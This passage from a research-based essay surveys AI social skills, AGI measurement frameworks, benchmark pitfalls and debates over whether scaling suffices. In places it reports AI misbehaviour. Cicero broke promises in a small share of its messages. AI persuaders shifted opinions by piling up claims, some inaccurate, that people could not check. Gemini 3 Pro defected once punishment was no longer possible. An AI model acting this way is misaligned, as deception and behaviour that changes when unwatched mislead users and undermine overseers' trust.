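4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

The planner has to assume that people are neither perfectly rational nor entirely predictable from habit. If the other players' behaviour stays the same, it gives each possible action a probability proportional to:

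*H* × e^(*V* / λ)

*H* is the action's probability under the model of human play, *V* is the action's value to the player, and λ controls how closely the player sticks to human habits. Suppose people in a certain position betray their ally 20% of the time, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more than loyalty. The predicted chance of betrayal is 22% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and 97% with λ = 0.02. Bakhtin and colleagues used the same idea in self-play to stop Cicero from drifting into strategies that human allies would not understand.

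Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI. It won 25.8% of the points on average, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But it planned its messages only around the current turn's moves, without considering how they might affect its relationships later in the game.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, questioned whether Cicero had succeeded through negotiation. They ran 24 games and told players in advance that a computer was taking part. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with the 14 or so they would have won if everyone had played equally well. Cicero also controlled more territory than people did when playing the same country, so it seems to have been the better strategist.

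Cicero was less persuasive than people, however. People took up 10.9% of its suggestions that would change their plans, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other people. They also thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet by the researchers' count, Cicero broke its word to people in 0.76% of messages, while people broke their word to each other in 1.5%. The program that counted broken promises was often mistaken, so these two figures are rough. If they are approximately right, people trusted Cicero less although it kept its word more often, and an agent that keeps its promises may still have trouble getting people to work with it.

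Current language models can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general chat models in a harness and found that larger ones generally scored higher, though error rates were still 6 to 14%. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate, but by only 0.65 points with negotiation, a difference that could be due to chance. Skill at planning moves therefore didn't carry over directly to making deals.

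### Language models in repeated games

Researchers often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But over ten rounds, two cooperators get 30 points each and two defectors get only 10, so cooperation can make sense as long as the other player can reward it later. A purely selfish player defects in the last round because no later reward is possible.

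Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including this one:

| Player | Overall cooperation | First round of ten | Last round of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99 to 100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |
| People, in earlier studies | about 37% in single games | | 10 to 20% |

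The models differed much less in games where players only had to coordinate or compete. The more cooperative models did not demand a smaller share when dividing money, so cooperation was a poor guide to how hard a model would bargain. Affonso thinks that each developer's training produces a distinctive "strategic personality". This is plausible for Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. His claim that OpenAI's models became less cooperative with each generation is weaker, because the lowest scores came from small models and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

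A good player has to notice what kind of partner it has and whether they will meet again, so a high cooperation rate doesn't by itself show skill. A player that always cooperates with someone who always defects gets nothing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), players were told that their partners would keep changing, which removes most of the reason to build a reputation. People cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several small open models did so more than 80% of the time. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But when a partner switched strategy halfway through, the models took longer than people to adapt.

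Models have also had trouble taking turns. Suppose two friends want to spend each evening together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. A shared evening is worth 10 points to the friend who hears their favourite and 7 to the other, while an evening apart is worth 0 to both. By alternating, they would average 8.5 each. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated, and changing the wording or the rewards did not fix this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, coordination improved significantly when researchers prompted the model to think about the other player before choosing. The prompt also made human players more likely to believe that their partner was human.

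All these results call for caution because small changes in wording can alter a model's decisions, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) points out. The models may also recognize the prisoner's dilemma from textbooks and play the way those recommend.

Models can fail as a group even when their interests don't conflict. The teammates that failed in the simulated house had the same goal, as did the two copies of Gemini that did worse than a single copy on the Tower of Hanoi. They had trouble getting the right information to each other and keeping to one plan.

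### Persuading people

In one social skill, AI has overtaken experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June, compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The results show how much further opinions moved than after a neutral chat:

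| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

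The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The experiment's rules somewhat increased the AI's speed advantage, because people could not paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

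When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Social competence requires much more than shifting a stranger's opinion in 14 minutes. The AI never had to keep a promise, settle a conflict of interest or change its own mind when the other person was right. It could persuade people by making more claims than they could check, which takes little understanding of them. A colleague who did this every day would win some arguments, but people would eventually stop believing her.

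### Learning from other people

People learn many of their social and practical skills from each other, which saves much trial and error. One demonstration can show a sequence of steps that random attempts would almost never find. A teacher also chooses what to demonstrate. Vygotsky thought that good teachers work with tasks a child can do with help but not yet alone, a range he called the zone of proximal development. Adams and colleagues explain that he also believed that thought begins as speech, which children first produce aloud and later silently, and that every culture hands down tools such as books and calculators that shape how children think.

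The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains that such tools keep improving because children copy others faithfully, which preserves an invention long enough for someone to improve it. The next generation then starts from the better version. He compares this to a ratchet, which turns forward and doesn't slip back. He also stresses joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This lets the child work out what the adult is trying to show.

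In an article for The Conversation, the three researchers behind the Common Model of Cognition say that an AGI will have to interact with people and other AGIs and learn efficiently from them. Their example is Rosie, a Soar agent that has learned from human teachers to play games and to use a mobile robot to deliver packages and patrol buildings.

Bakshi, a lawyer, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions and ways of passing on knowledge, and that no improvement to a single architecture can produce AGI by itself. His evidence includes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence depends on a "collective brain" that builds up knowledge over generations.

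Language models already absorb culture through text. No one person could have invented algebra, medicine and contract law, but a model can learn a good deal about all three in training. It also learns many conventions that help people coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark, and a model that has read about New York could make the same guess. If AGI means matching an individual person's abilities, it doesn't matter much whether the knowledge behind those abilities came from a teacher or a training run.

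This reply is convincing for knowledge that people have written down, but less so for the habits of a particular office, which a newcomer learns by watching and being corrected. A model with fixed weights can keep such lessons only as notes. Contributing to culture is also different from absorbing it, though the mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in October suggest that models can make some contributions. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to tell whether general intelligence requires groups or whether groups were just how people acquired it.

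### Trust over months

Trust and shared norms are probably the hardest part of social ability to measure. Colleagues may need months to learn whom they can rely on, whereas a ten-round prisoner's dilemma takes minutes and Cicero's games took about two hours. Researchers also can't restart a working relationship to repeat a test, as they can with a game. Many norms are unwritten too. Whether the invoice agent should correct an accountant's spreadsheet or speak to her first may depend on the office, the accountant and what happened last time.

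A short trial can easily miss the behaviour that matters. If an agent had a 1% chance each week of revealing something told to it in confidence, there would be a 90% chance that it didn't do so during a ten-week trial, but about a 41% chance that it did so at least once in a year. Gemini 3 Pro showed a worse problem, because its behaviour depended on whether anyone could still punish it. It would have seemed fairly cooperative in a test that stopped after nine rounds.

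Developers also replace models more often than companies replace staff. A business might have spent six months learning how far it could trust an agent built on GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated in half of its games, and then switched to GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated.

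## How progress toward general intelligence is measured

Dozens of test scores are available for comparing AI models, but most tests cover only one kind of skill. A high score in mathematics does not indicate whether a model will remember an instruction or keep a secret. Two groups of researchers have proposed scoring many abilities separately and comparing each with human performance.

### Ten areas from psychology

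Hendrycks and colleagues based their scheme on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to read well. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain such patterns. If a vocabulary test and a reading test both depend on verbal ability, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between their scores should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists start with the correlations and infer the abilities from them.

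The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of these into narrow ones, such as scanning a maze for the way out. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, though some psychologists dispute it.

Each of the ten areas in the AGI scheme is worth 10 points out of 100:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
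| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a novel draft from yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
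| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area's points are split among narrow abilities in fixed shares. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. Adaptation means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each guess. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

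The scheme describes tasks but has no fixed test, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Graders can easily replace a test that has become too simple, but two of them could give the same model different totals. The human standard is also rather loose, since a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and many well-educated adults would presumably score less.

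In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses the later GPT-5.4 would do better in a harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubts it would reach 100%. He also thinks a system could score 100% and still lack abilities that are hard to test.

### A profile measured against people

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back a habitual response. They also list two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require several of the others to work together.

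Under one proposal, a large sample of people would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. If a system did better than 620 of 1,000 people on the reasoning tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. The result would be ten percentiles, one for each ability tested, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The questions should stay private so that models cannot be trained on them, and an independent organization should check both the tests and the results.

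The two schemes put several abilities in different places:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mostly under long-term memory storage, with adaptation under reasoning | A separate faculty with six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others |
| Reasoning | One area, which also includes planning and theory of mind | A separate faculty, with planning under executive functions |
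| Social ability | Spread across several areas, with theory of mind under reasoning and reading faces under vision | A composite faculty that includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception |
| Knowing what one does not know | Four points for not making up answers | Part of metacognition, a separate faculty |
| Speed | One of the ten areas | Measured alongside the ten faculties |

A model could therefore score 100% under the first scheme without negotiating or cooperating with anyone. Neither scheme scores architecture. Burnell and colleagues would give the same profile to a Soar agent and a language model in a harness if they performed equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds, but they don't award points for a particular kind of memory or decision cycle either.

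The profiles in DeepMind's paper describe hypothetical systems because good tests for several faculties did not yet exist. To help fill these gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, GAUGE measures whether a model that recognizes its uncertainty then declines to answer. A model can recognize its uncertainty and still answer. zxsimon and a teammate won a prize in the executive functions track, as zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. These tests could supply parts of a profile, but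 a full profile would still need results from a large, representative human sample.

### What an average hides

The total in the first scheme is an arithmetic mean, which adds the ten scores and divides by ten. A geometric mean multiplies them instead:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, and its geometric mean is also 0 because it scored zero for memory storage.

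The geometric mean makes a missing ability obvious, but it is very sensitive to small differences near zero. If one lucky answer or a generous grader had raised GPT-5's memory storage score to 1%, its geometric mean would have jumped to 39%, while its arithmetic mean would barely have changed.

Treating the weakest ability as the limit makes sense when a job needs that ability and nothing else in the system can replace it. A model that kept nothing from one day to the next could not manage a six-month building project, however well it reasoned. If its harness saved good notes, memory might no longer be the limit. The rule makes much less sense for general intelligence. A person born deaf could score zero on auditory processing, but it would be absurd to conclude that they had no general intelligence.

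Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that the total score alone could be misleading and recommend publishing all ten area scores with it. They also accept that weighting the areas equally is only one reasonable choice. If memory storage made up half the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32% instead of 57%.

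Percentiles have a similar difficulty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but probably still a minority. A system could therefore fall below the median on two or three faculties and still have abilities about as broad as a typical person's.

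### Contaminated and faulty questions

Contamination can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 200-question test but has already seen the answers to 50 of the questions. It will get those 50 right, along with about 90 of the other 150, and score 70%.

It is often hard to tell whether a model saw a test's questions during training, as Apple's researchers found with the AIME, a mathematics competition. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones, much as a team at Apple did in 2024 with school mathematics problems. This can detect memorized answers. It is less useful when a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar problems, because the model may really have improved at that type of problem but at nothing else.

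Tests can also contain mistakes, as FrontierMath and Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles did. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 90%. A model that scores 97% on that test has probably seen the key or learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Private questions are harder to contaminate, but fewer people can find errors in them, which is a good reason for the independent checks that Burnell and colleagues want.

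### The system and the people it is compared with

A score also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra got different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. According to ARC Prize, the higher score cost about $19,000 to achieve and the lower one about $26,000. TNW reports that, on the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the higher-scoring harness used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

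Burnell and colleagues would score the complete system, but they admit that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. The zero for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme raises the same question. Several of the scheme's tasks, such as recalling an address or a grocery list, would be easy for an agent that saved notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this kind of external memory as a workaround, but graders could reasonably disagree about whether to give points for it.

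The same system can give different answers to the same question. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts that DeepMind released on 24 November to check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. A high average score can hide occasional errors that would matter to someone who asks the same question every day.

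*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. As with ARC-AGI-3, this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. If ten people tried the same 100 puzzles and exactly two of them solved each puzzle, people could solve 100% of the puzzles, but their average score would be 20%. A machine that scored 60% would be well below the 100% given for humans but would score three times as high as the average person.

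### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

A test made for people can measure something else in a machine. One question in the Hendrycks scheme is which letter is missing from "do_r". A person who can't answer it probably reads badly. GPT-4 got no points for letters because it received text as tokens and could not easily examine the letters inside them. It still scored two out of three for reading comprehension, so its letter score indicated very little about how well it understood a page.

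The same problem affects theory of mind, for which GPT-5 received full marks. The scheme's example question is the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps. In the SimpleToM study, GPT-5 did very well on such questions but much worse at predicting what people would do. Knowing what Mary believes is good evidence that an adult can predict what she will do, but weaker evidence that a model can.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory depends on correlations like these, which were found in people. A person with excellent mathematics can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so a psychologist might learn little from testing it. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computing used in pretraining. This suggests that models may also have a common factor,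 though it could mostly reflect how much training they had. The finding doesn't show that their abilities divide into the same ten areas as human abilities.

Human tests are still useful, but researchers should test an ability in several formats and check whether the results predict what a model can do on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues say this work is still needed for their ten faculties. For example, they expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they have not yet measured how strong the connection is.

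### Testing abilities and testing work

A company could test the invoice agent on a month of real invoices instead of testing each ability separately. This test would include the company's own software and staff. It would also reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as an agent forgetting to apply an instruction while writing code, even though it can recall the instruction and write good code. Burnell and colleagues consider tests like this essential before anyone puts a system to work.

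Testing an agent on a job is less useful for finding out why it failed or how well it would do a different job. Two agents might each mishandle half the invoices, one because it forgets which customers need the old date format and the other because it misunderstands the accountant. A better memory would help only the first. A profile of each agent's abilities could show this difference, and it might also help a hospital decide whether to try either agent on work that doesn't involve invoices.

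Measuring a system's economic value and measuring its abilities can lead to different conclusions about whether it is AGI. According to Todd, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition while lacking an ability that few jobs need. Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic standards because the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

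### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he was referring to GPT-6 Astra, which had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang therefore had a financial interest in the claim. Hours later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such claims, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, quotes both men and agrees with Huang's conclusion.

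Huang had made a similar claim earlier in the year. The blog post *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (akitaonrails, 2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested AGI would be an AI able to start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and Huang replied that he thought we had achieved it. ARC-AGI-3 would be poor evidence for this, since its games don't involve customers, employees or money.

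Marcus has a much broader standard. He argued in an earlier essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not enough to establish general intelligence. He is also one of the many co-authors of the Hendrycks definition, under which one test can matter little. ARC-AGI-3 mainly involves on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points on the Hendrycks scale. If Astra had full marks for reasoning and otherwise matched GPT-5, its total would be 60%. Astra is probably better than GPT-5 in other areas too, but its ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show by how much.

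ARC Prize was much more impressed by the result. It found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and praised how efficiently it learned. But ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and the games test only a small part of its standard for AGI, which covers every skill a human can acquire.

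Forrester's definition of AGI, published in August 2025, requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra learned the games within a session and wrote its own software libraries while playing, which Forrester counted as building tools. Forrester considered Astra's collaboration weak but still put it in the first of four stages, "competent" AGI. A system at this stage works within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would call such a system narrow AI, so the AGI label depends heavily on Forrester's choice of stages.

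These standards lead to different conclusions about the same model:

| Person or organization | Standard | Conclusion about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | None given in September | AGI |
| Forrester | Learns, collaborates and builds tools, at first under close supervision | AGI, but barely competent |
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | A major advance, with no claim of AGI |
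| Marcus | Broad intelligence, which success on separate tasks cannot establish | Huang has not shown that it is AGI |

In February 2026, several months before Astra, Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief executive had another standard, "true creativity", which includes the ability to think of the right scientific questions. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, left creativity out of their ten faculties, partly because they think it may be difficult to measure objectively.

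A six-month trial in an unfamiliar job would do more to settle the disagreement than another run of ARC-AGI-3, which would do little. The trial would also help settle whether AGI needs lasting changes to the weights. Hassabis considers continual learning one of the remaining hurdles to AGI, the Hendrycks scheme gives a tenth of its points to storing new memories, and Forrester gave Astra only a bare pass for learning because it lost what it had learned at the end of each session.

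## Whether new breakthroughs are needed

Most researchers in the main surveys have doubted that current methods are enough, but they have never agreed on what to add. If an agent failed a six-month trial in a new job, some researchers would still give the same kind of model more training, while others would look for a new method.

### What researchers have said in surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people, who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, belonged to the Greek AI association, or were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The 170 who replied chose the approaches that "might contribute the most" to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They could choose more than one:

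| Type of approach | Share choosing each one |
|---|---|
| Studying minds and brains | Cognitive science 47.9%; algorithms discovered by studying the brain 42.0%; copying a whole brain into a computer 29.0% |
| Designing a complete agent | Integrated cognitive architectures 42.0%; systems with bodies 34.9%; robotics 4.1% |
| Learning from data with more computing power | Neural networks 39.6%; faster hardware 37.3%; large datasets 35.5% |
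| Imitating evolution or swarms | Evolutionary methods 29.0%; swarm intelligence 13.6% |
| Logic and mathematics | Systems based on logic 21.3%; algorithmic complexity theory 20.7%; Bayesian nets 2.6% |
| Something else | Methods that nobody knows yet 32.5%; other methods that someone already knows 23.7% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

Language models depend on neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, each of which fewer than 40% of respondents chose. Some of the answers are hard to interpret, because 17.8% said that no method would ever contribute, but only 4.1% said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom call the list an eclectic mix and attach little importance to the particular options.

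In the best-known recent survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to Landymore in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

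The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies. "Scaling up" is also vague, since it could mean only making models bigger or also include new ways of training them.

A panel of 24 researchers wrote the accompanying report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the obstacles they identified: long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning, and interaction with the real world.

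Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 27% of AI experts agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. AI safety researchers, the group most worried about AGI, were also the most confident in existing paradigms, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 2.3 for academics and 2.4 for engineers.

Both surveys predate GPT-5. Most of the larger surveys ask when AGI will arrive rather than how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It also notes that rewording a question can change the answers substantially, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. The two surveys are good evidence that most researchers doubted present methods in early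 2025, but much weaker evidence that those doubts were correct.

### More training with present methods

The case for present methods begins with how predictably they have improved. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) discusses scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. A simple version uses computing power alone:

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, and developers find *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to smaller models. They can then estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. The formula also shows why lowering the loss gets expensive. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

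A small fall in loss can still matter if it raises a model's success rate on some task from zero to 1%. Reinforcement learning then has successes to reward, and might raise the rate to 90%. The developer can move on to tasks twice as long, on which the improved model sometimes succeeds, and repeat the process. If this always worked, every missing ability would just be a task on which models don't yet succeed often enough. But each stage needs a way to check the results, and a model that has completed every stage still has fixed weights once deployed.

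Scaling still delivers results, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start", Hassabis says in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and argues that language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei's prediction that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and notes that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Many critics of scaling also have a financial interest, since LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have all founded companies to pursue other ideas.

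### One or two missing breakthroughs

Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He listed continual learning, better memory, context windows that store only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He thought it an open question whether scaling existing ideas would provide these, but leaned towards needing something new. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, but not that they would be all of it.

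The next month he added consistency and creativity to the list of what current AI systems lack, Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He said a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question differently. He expected AGI in five to eight years.

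By October he had shortened this to two to three years. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article about his interview with The Wall Street Journal, reports that he still held AGI to a very demanding standard. He dismissed gains on popular benchmarks as narrow optimization and wanted a system capable of original thought. He proposed training an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and testing whether it can produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. The test would be hard to run fairly, because developers would have to keep every later idea out of the training data and might not have enough older text to train a good model.

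The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* objects that Hassabis's forecasts don't fit his lists of what AGI still needs, because researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades and he doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. The post suggests forecasting each problem separately, which it argues would make most people expect AGI later. For example, if five problems each had a 70% chance of being solved within five years and the chances were independent, the chance of solving all five in that time would be only about 17%.

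But the problems on Hassabis's list are closely related. A good method of continual learning might also improve memory and planning, in which case the true chance could be much nearer 70%. The age of a problem is not a very reliable guide either. Researchers had worked on automated reasoning since the 1950s, and then language models improved dramatically at it within two years.

Khoja and Hiscott expect AGI to need only one standard breakthrough, in long-term memory, along with ordinary engineering. They argue partly from the fact that some weaknesses vary a lot between companies. GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, while Claude models did so much less often. If one company has mostly fixed a problem, the others probably don't need a scientific discovery to fix it. They also extrapolate from recent progress, such as the rise in scores on MindCube, a test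 of spatial memory, from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5. This argument is weaker, since a score can rise quickly and still level off below human performance.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the Hendrycks scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His dates are close to Hassabis's, but a model could reach AGI by Khoja's standard without being able to make a discovery like relativity, an ability Hassabis considers essential.

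### A different foundation

In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted LeCun as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He would start instead from world models, and Sutton would start from agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutskever is less specific. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

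Neurosymbolic researchers want to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI needs a more structured understanding of the world, which "means integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger".

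In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue for a new cognitive architecture. They distinguish a system's own intelligence from the intelligence its developers supply. Developers who work to beat a particular benchmark may do the difficult thinking themselves and leave the system no better at adapting to anything else. Voss and Jovanović say an AGI must learn continuously, form its own concepts and control its own thinking, and they consider it "extremely unlikely" that minor enhancements will turn language models into one.

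No system built on any of these alternatives has come close to the range of tasks that language models can do. But language models have also received far more money and computing power, which weakens this as evidence against the alternatives. AMI Labs has about $1 billion in funding, a tiny fraction of what the largest companies spend on data centres each year.

The alternatives to large language models may also end up being combined with them. AlphaProof combined a neural network with a proof checker, and a robot could use a language model to understand instructions and a world model to plan its movements. LeCun and Hassabis would then disagree mostly about which part deserved the credit, since LeCun could say that the robot depended on his world-model approach and Hassabis could say that it still needed a large pretrained model.

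### How earlier doubts turned out

Researchers have often thought that an ability was far off or would need new principles. BBVA OpenMind recalls that people expected AI to take many years to beat the best players at Go, until AlphaGo beat the reigning champion in 2016. In a talk that O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot* summarizes, Marcus said that common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning might need other paradigms than deep learning. He argued in Nautilus in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, giving examples such as a system that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it. The results so far are mixed:

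| Ability | Where it stands in late 2026 | How developers got there |
|---|---|---|
| Champion-level Go | Reached in 2016 | Human games, search and self-play |
| Difficult mathematical reasoning | Reached, including some new theorems with checked proofs | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought, with verifiers |
| Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | Reached on ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning models, with a harness that preserved their reasoning |
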